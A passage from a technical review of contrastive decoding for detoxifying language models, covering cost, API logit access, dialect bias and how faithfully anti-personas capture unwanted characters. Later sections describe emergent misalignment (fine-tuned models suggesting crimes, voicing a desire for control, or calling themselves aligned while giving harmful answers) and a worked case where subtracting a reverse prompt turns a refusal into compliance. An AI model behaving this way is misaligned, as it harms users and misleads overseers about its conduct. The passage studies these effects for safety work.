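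The advantage reverses on a busy server, which already batches many users' conversations together and is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. Each anti-persona takes a place in the batch that another user could have had, so the server can handle only about half as many conversations.

The same applies to steering against several attributes. Niu and colleagues say that soft prompts for different attributes can share a batch without slowing generation. This is plausible while the GPU has spare capacity, but each additional prompt still adds the arithmetic of a full forward pass.

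The anti-persona also needs a second key-value cache. This cache stores what the model's attention layers have computed for earlier tokens, so that the model does not have to process the whole text again for each new one. The program can't reuse the first cache because the anti-persona puts a different prompt before the conversation, which changes the stored values. In Llama-2-70B, the second cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens.

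An expert and anti-expert also need caches, and a smaller model can need a larger one. Llama-2-7B stores about 0.52 MB per token, more than the 70-billion-parameter model, because it lacks the larger model's memory-saving form of attention. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models would need 4.2 GB for the same 4,000 tokens, plus 28 GB for weights. With Llama 2, the anti-persona therefore uses less memory however many conversations the server handles.

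Prompt caching, which saves the key-value cache of a text that many requests share, helps only a little. The server can process the anti-persona's description once and reuse the result for every user. But the cached values for each token depend on all the text before it, so the server must still process the user's message separately under each prompt, including twice through any 5,000-token document the user pastes in. Putting the description after the document would let both prompts share the document's cache, though it might change how well the description evokes the character.

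### Reducing the number of passes

Speculative sampling can recover much of the time an anti-persona costs. Normally a small model guesses several tokens ahead and a large model checks all of them in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. Dekoninck and colleagues adapted this to formulas that combine several prompts:

1. The model writes a few tokens using only part of the formula, such as the ordinary prompt.
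2. It processes all of these tokens under the other prompt in a single pass.
3. The program computes the full formula for each token and accepts or rejects the tokens in order.
4. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement and discards the guesses that follow.

The rule for accepting tokens gives each output the same probability it would have without the shortcut. Dekoninck and colleagues timed the method on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and also used a simple program that guessed each token from the previous one.

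| | Milliseconds per token, ordinary | Milliseconds per token, speculative |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 24.9 | 22.8 |
| Two prompts | 48.4 to 49.3 | 30.4 to 33.0 |
| Four prompts | 97.0 | 43.3 to 46.1 |

Without speculation, a second prompt doubled the time, which suggests that the program ran the prompts one after the other instead of batching them. With speculation, the second prompt added only 22% to 33% to the original 24.9 milliseconds.

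However, every formula in this test added a persona, such as a formal or happy one, and none subtracted one. The saving also shrinks as steering gets stronger, because the program rejects more guesses. The chance of accepting a guess is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of each token's probabilities before and after steering. In the example with "thanked", "insulted" and "walked", this chance is 64% at a contrast strength of 1 and 49% at a strength of 2. The prompts agree on many words in real text, so the average should be higher, but strong subtraction will probably save less time than the table suggests.

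Classifiers benefit less because, in Dekoninck and colleagues' method, they have to score the candidates at every token rather than after the model has written several.

Another way to save time is to steer only where it would change the output. In Liu and colleagues' tests, proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the task, and most often near the beginning. A program that could predict these positions could skip most of the extra passes. Steering only the first few tokens didn't work well, because the untuned model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

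Some methods avoid the extra passes, including two rival methods that Lu and colleagues tested. LM-Steer learns a matrix from toxic text and uses it to adjust each word's vector, so the model runs only once per token. Task arithmetic subtracts the effect of toxic fine-tuning from the model's weights in advance. UniDetox and the data cleaning in *Detoxification for LLM* also leave the final model at its normal speed, but like task arithmetic they change its weights, so they are not guided decoding.

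### Access to logits

The methods differ in how much access they need to a model's logits. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can obtain all of them, but users of a commercial API usually can't.

| | Needed to build | Needed from the base model at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-persona | A written description | Logits under two prompts |
| Soft prompt | Toxic text and the model's weights | Logits with and without inserted vectors |
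| Anti-expert, with or without an expert | Labelled text and a small model with the same vocabulary | Logits under one prompt |
| FUDGE | Labelled text | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
| PPLM | Labelled text and the model's hidden states | Hidden states and gradients |

APIs have rarely returned log-probabilities for the full vocabulary. OpenAI's API returned 100 log-probabilities per token for GPT-3 but only five for GPT-3.5. In 2025 it returned at most 20, and only for some models, while Anthropic's API returned none. Providers change these limits often. Liu and colleagues urged companies to share output probabilities so that customers could adapt a model without seeing its weights.

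An anti-expert is less affected than an anti-persona when the API returns only a short list of the most likely tokens. The developer runs the anti-expert locally and has all of its logits, so the only missing values are the base model's logits for unlikely tokens, which truncation would usually exclude anyway. With an anti-persona, both lists come from the API, and a token on the base model's list may be missing from the anti-persona's. The developer then knows only that its probability under the anti-persona is no higher than the lowest one listed. Substituting that lowest value would still penalise the tokens the anti-persona makes most likely, but would understate how unlikely it makes the missing ones.

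Steering through an API also requires a separate request for each token, because the developer has to choose the token before the model can continue. For a 500-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt, the requests would contain about 625,000 input tokens, since each one repeats the prompt and the reply so far. An anti-persona would double this to 1.25 million, while an anti-expert on the developer's own computer would add nothing to the API bill. Prompt caching could make the repeated text cheaper. The API must let the model continue a partly written reply, which GPT-3.5's did not.

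## How faithfully each captures the unwanted character

The subtraction is faithful if it penalises what the unwanted character would say and leaves everything else alone. A method can do one without the other. If a developer wants to suppress racism, an anti-persona that is merely rude will miss racism in polite language. An anti-expert trained on angry comments may catch the racism but also penalise harmless slang.

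Toxicity scores are weak evidence of how faithfully an anti-persona or anti-expert captures the unwanted character. A lower score shows that the unwanted behaviour became rarer, but almost any change that pushes a model away from its most likely words after a toxic prompt will lower the score. Experiments that replace the unwanted character with something meaningless provide better evidence.

### The villain and the juggler

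Zhong and colleagues tested whether ROSE, which subtracts the logits under a reverse prompt, works better when that prompt makes the model behave worse. For various reverse prompts, they measured how far accuracy on CValues questions fell when the model answered under the prompt alone, and how much it rose when ROSE subtracted the prompt's logits. The drop and the gain were strongly correlated, as one would expect if the gains came from capturing a bad character.

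However, their own control suggests that much of the gain comes from something else. They had ChatGPT replace the words of the safe system prompt with random ones, which turned the assistant into a "polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler". They then subtracted the logits under this prompt, and under several alternatives, from Alpaca-7B's logits under the safe prompt. SafetyBench, the second test in the table, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mental health, privacy and illegal activities.

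| Subtracted prompt | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing subtracted | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| No system prompt | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Juggler | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Safe prompt with key words reversed | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Villain written by hand | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

On CValues, subtracting the villain prompt gained 3.7 points and subtracting the juggler prompt gained 2.9, a difference of only 0.8 points, or about 13 of the 1,712 questions. The juggler prompt most likely helps because it contains no safety instructions, so subtracting it exaggerates whatever those instructions add. Dong and colleagues deliberately use the same effect when they subtract a default assistant.

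The juggler persona didn't help on SafetyBench, and subtracting the model with no system prompt lowered scores by up to five points. This may be because the model already gets many of the answers right without the safe prompt, so subtracting its logits penalises correct answers. A villain persona that favours wrong answers avoids this problem. Its gains were small, but it was the only option that improved all three scores.

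The correlation and the control are compatible because a prompt can lower accuracy by making the model malicious, by confusing it or by leaving out the safety instructions, and the correlation doesn't separate these causes. Zhong and colleagues also tried subtracting a much smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, which had the same instruction training as Alpaca. ROSE beat this method by a large margin on all three tests they used, so subtracting an arbitrary weaker model isn't enough.

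### Reversing the description

In *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) applied a stricter control to self-debiasing. They reasoned that if the method works because of its description, reversing the description should make the output worse. GPT-2 Large continued 1,200 of the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with λ set to 100. They replaced the six original descriptions with opposites such as "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", then random letters, then single spaces.

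| Description | Toxic continuations | Average of six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.9% | 22.2% |
| Original | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| Opposite | 31.7% | 13.0% |
| Random letters | 37.9% | 15.8% |
| Single space | 45.2% | 19.0% |

Steering away from politeness produced about three-quarters of the average reduction that the original descriptions did, even though it should have made the model ruder. Random letters produced half as much as the original descriptions.

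Part of the cause is probably that self-debiasing penalises a word if any one of its six templates makes that word more likely. If six meaningless templates each raised or lowered a word's probability at random, at least one would raise it 98% of the time. At λ = 100, a rise of three percentage points cuts the word's probability to a twentieth before rescaling. The method would then penalise nearly every likely word, and after a toxic prompt many of the likely words are toxic. The results with single spaces fit this explanation. Those six templates were identical, so they gave only one chance to penalise each word, and they had the smallest effect.

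Another problem with the opposite descriptions may be that saying a text contains respectful language suggests that respect is in doubt. Schick and colleagues made a similar argument about the phrase "not racist".

GPT-2's poor ability to follow instructions probably contributed too. Morabito and colleagues also tested a plain instruction to be positive, polite and kind, without any subtraction. On text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, the instruction reduced the average share of continuations with an unwanted attribute from 11.9% to 7.2%, and reversing it raised the share to 32.6%. GPT-2 failed the same reversal test. The researchers could not run self-debiasing on GPT-3 because OpenAI did not release its full probabilities, so these results don't show whether a better model would have fixed the method.

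Schick and colleagues' self-diagnosis experiments suggest that using a larger model might help. Larger models recognised unwanted text better and relied less on a definition of it. When the question mentioned only "toxic language", without defining it, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still worked reasonably well. GPT2-XL's toxicity judgements had a correlation of 0.64 with Perspective's scores, compared with 0.65 for human annotators on a different, smaller sample.

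But a description can fail to match the fault even when the model interprets it correctly. This is probably why self-debiasing made bias about sexual orientation worse on CrowS-Pairs. The share of pairs in which BERT-base scored the more stereotyped sentence higher rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. The description covered discrimination in general, while the test measured which group the model was more likely to insult.

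### When a safe model plays the villain

Chat models understand descriptions much better than GPT-2 did, but their safety training makes them worse at playing bad people. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, by Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), gave five open models profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral. GPT-4o scored how well the models played the characters in three-character scenes. Scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than the other scenes, whose averages ranged from 24.9 to 44.8. Scores differed little between famous and invented characters.

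Preference training seems to cause much of the gap. Jun and colleagues compared OLMo-3.1-32B before and after training on people's preferences between answers. After the training, the model's fidelity score rose slightly in mostly moral scenes, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in mostly immoral ones.

The loss is also uneven. Jun and colleagues found that models portrayed personality traits such as extraversion fairly well but did much worse on a bad character's morality and goals. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that fidelity declined steadily as characters became less moral, that "deceitful" and "manipulative" were among the hardest traits to portray, and that strongly safety-trained models were affected most. An anti-persona built on such a model may therefore sound like a villain without reproducing a villain's goals. Subtracting it would penalise sneering but might miss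 a polite attempt at manipulation.

A model that plays a villain poorly can still produce useful logits, because the subtraction needs only a difference in the right direction. Jun and colleagues showed that the logits still reflected some of the villain's character. They computed logits under the full profile and under a version without the immoral parts, then amplified the difference with Dong and colleagues' formula at α = 1. In mostly immoral scenes, the fidelity score rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral-Small.

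It might seem that a developer should amplify a weak villain in this way before subtracting it. But if the comparison is with the base model itself, this only raises the contrast strength. Let γ be the amount of amplification:

(1+α)z − α[z⁻ + γ(z⁻ − z)] = z + α(1+γ)(z − z⁻)

The right-hand side is the ordinary expert-free formula with strength α(1+γ). Amplification adds something new only if it compares the villain with a different prompt, such as the cleaned profile. That profile has the same name and background as the villain, so the comparison cancels them out.

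Strengthening the contrast won't help if the difference points the wrong way. Si and colleagues' results with ROSE suggested that a reverse prompt can make a model more cautious instead of less. This could happen when a user makes a harmful request and the model is choosing between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance.

| | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Logits under the ordinary prompt | 3.0 | 1.0 |
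| Logits under the reverse prompt | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary minus 0.5 × reverse | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Both prompts favour refusal, with probabilities of 88% and 99%, but compliance scores higher after the subtraction. In general, if refusal leads by g under the ordinary prompt and by g⁻ under the reverse prompt, compliance scores higher after a subtraction with weight c whenever g⁻ is greater than g/c. Here g is 2 and c is 0.5, so a lead above 4 under the reverse prompt is enough.

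The usual safeguards don't prevent this. Under the ordinary prompt, compliance is more than a tenth as likely as refusal, so truncation with a 10% threshold would keep it. Self-debiasing never raises a token's score directly, but it would lower refusal's score because refusal becomes more likely. At λ = 50, the probability of refusal would fall from 88% to 7%.

### What an anti-expert learns from its corpus

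An anti-expert doesn't have this problem, since fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse. But it also learns other features of its training text. A matched expert cancels features that are equally common in harmless comments, such as "lol", but not those that are more common in the toxic set, even if they are harmless.

Dialect is the best-documented example. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on datasets of hateful and abusive tweets. In one study, models trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were also more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Words for minority groups have a similar problem, because people often use them in abuse.

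Suppose that "ain't" is three times as common in the comments labelled toxic as in those labelled harmless. The anti-expert then gives the word three times the probability that the expert does. At α = 2, the strength used for DExperts, the formula divides the word's probability by nine before rescaling. It would apply the same penalty to an insult that had the same ratio.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2 Medium with several detoxification methods trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, then measured how much worse it predicted harmless tweets. Some tweets came in two versions, one in African American English and one in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Others mentioned minority groups, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned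 tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

GeDi is the closest of these methods to DExperts. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. When crowdworkers judged which continuation stayed on topic better, they chose GeDi's over unsteered GPT-2's half as often for prompts in African American English as for prompts in White-Aligned English.

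*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) also found that reducing toxicity made models worse at covering texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, but it used the same kind of labels, so it probably has the same fault to some degree.

The bias persists in newer systems, including the reward models that developers use both to train chat models and to guide decoding. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American texts and frequently scored these texts below equivalents in mainstream English. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reports that adding a little toxic data to the training of Llama models made their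 output much more toxic after input in African American English but hardly changed it after standard English. The effect was stronger in larger models. An anti-expert trains on toxic text alone, so it could form an even stronger link between the dialect and abuse.

Using a written description avoids biased labels, but the model may still have biases from pretraining. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they tended to prefer continuations in standard English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. If a model also associates the dialect with disrespect, an anti-persona described as disrespectful will favour the dialect, and the subtraction will then penalise it. Xu and colleagues expected prompts to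 show the same kind of bias as the trained methods but did not test them. Prompting may well be better here, but there is too little evidence to count this as an advantage.

### When narrow training produces a broad villain

Fine-tuning can also produce a character far worse than anything in the training text. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

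This breadth could help an anti-expert, because the subtraction might also penalise kinds of malice that the developer never collected examples of. But it could be harmful if the developer wants to suppress only wrong medical advice and instead subtracts a generally villainous character, including its sarcasm and criminal tendencies.

The unwanted character a model takes on also depends on its training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Training on subtly wrong advice led to fewer absurd answers and illegal suggestions than training on obviously wrong advice.

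An anti-expert trained on human comments, like the one in DExperts, may not become a broad villain. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that a harmful subject isn't enough to cause it, and that the responses' structure or phrasing typical of a language model plays an important part. SafeInfer's anti-expert, trained on harmful questions and answers, is closer to those conditions.

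A trained anti-expert can also be crude or inconsistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked models fine-tuned on harmful data to answer questionnaires in character. They chose extreme ratings more often than before fine-tuning and gave more varied answers when the same question was repeated in the same role. Such a model could still help penalise blatant abuse, but it would represent a subtle character poorly.

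### Do prompting and training reach the same character?

Some evidence suggests that prompting and training activate the same traits inside a model. In a technique from 2025, researchers prompt a model to show a trait and record how its internal activations change, which gives them a "persona vector" for that trait. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) computed such a vector for "evil" in Qwen2.5-14B, then fine-tuned the model on health questions with either evil or merely incorrect answers. Examples that moved the activations further along the evil vector led to more evil behaviour after training, and the evil answers moved them much further than the incorrect ones. Fine-tuning therefore pushed the model in a direction researchers had found by prompting.

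Wang and colleagues reached a similar result by starting from fine-tuned models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features, to find features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was active mainly on the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. It was also highly active on jailbreaks that prompt the model to adopt a persona, so at least some prompted villains activate the same feature as harmful fine-tuning.

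In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that training on bad advice also weakened features linked to the model's normal role as an assistant. Restoring the strongest of these brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested, so the trained model's bad behavior comes partly from the weakening of these features. If a villain prompt leaves them active, that could explain why the prompted character still refuses.

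In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared prompting and training more directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical people such as Darwin, either by prompting it or by fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character. They also trained a misaligned version of the model. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to estimate whether the model represented false statements as true. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They also had the model make a false claim and then challenged it.

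| | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to play a historical person | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompted roles also left the model's representation of truth almost unchanged, even though the model identified itself as the character every time. Light fine-tuning was shallow too, so the difference in depth doesn't depend only on whether a character is prompted or trained. The comparison also varies the character along with the method, since Darwin was not a villain. The misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, so a model can change deeply inside and still rarely behave like a villain.

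These results concern internal activations, while guided decoding uses only logits. A model playing Aristotle can give high logits to words saying that the Sun orbits the Earth while its activations still represent the claim as false. The subtraction would then penalise the intended words regardless of that internal representation. Conversely, two models can share a "toxic persona" feature and still assign different probabilities to the next word.

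The character's depth could matter more in a long reply. At each step, the unwanted character has to continue the steered model's text. After three polite sentences, a shallow villain may continue politely, leaving little to subtract. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't measure this, but their challenge test is similar because it checks whether a character persists under pressure. If villains behave like the historical characters, the contrast from a prompt or a lightly trained model will fade sooner than that from a deeply trained one.

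The limited direct evidence from outputs favours training. Subtracting a trained character worked better than subtracting a prompted one in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues on false answers and by Zhao and colleagues on harmful requests. Neither experiment shows that the trained character was closer to a real liar or villain.

### Testing fidelity before deployment

A developer can check fidelity with three fairly cheap tests, none of which needs a new benchmark.

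1. **Let the unwanted character write by itself.** Generate answers from z⁻ alone on perhaps 100 prompts that invite the unwanted behaviour and 100 ordinary ones. The first set shows whether the character does what the developer wants to suppress, and how often it refuses. The second shows which other habits it has. For long replies, give it the opening of a polite answer and see whether it stays in character.

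2. **Replace the character with a meaningless one.** For an anti-persona, subtract a nonsense prompt of similar length, and then the opposite description, at the same contrast strength. For an anti-expert, subtract a model fine-tuned on an equal amount of harmless text from the same source. Any improvement that remains doesn't depend on the character.

3. **Read the most penalised tokens.** Over a few thousand positions in ordinary text, compute log P⁻ − log P for each token that the base model finds plausible, or log P⁻ − log P⁺ if there is an expert. Average the result for each token and read the top hundred. Insults belong there, but "Muslim", "ain't" and "Sorry" do not.

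A character's description of itself can be misleading, so asking for one is not a reliable substitute for the first test. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. Some of the resulting models called themselves misaligned, while others often gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful output.

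To make the third test more sensitive, the developer can write the same harmless message in two dialects, or about two different groups, and compare the total penalty on each version. If one version gets a much larger penalty, a developer using an anti-persona can rewrite the description and repeat the test within minutes. A developer using an anti-expert has to relabel or rebalance the comments until the dialect is equally common in the toxic and harmless sets, and then train again.
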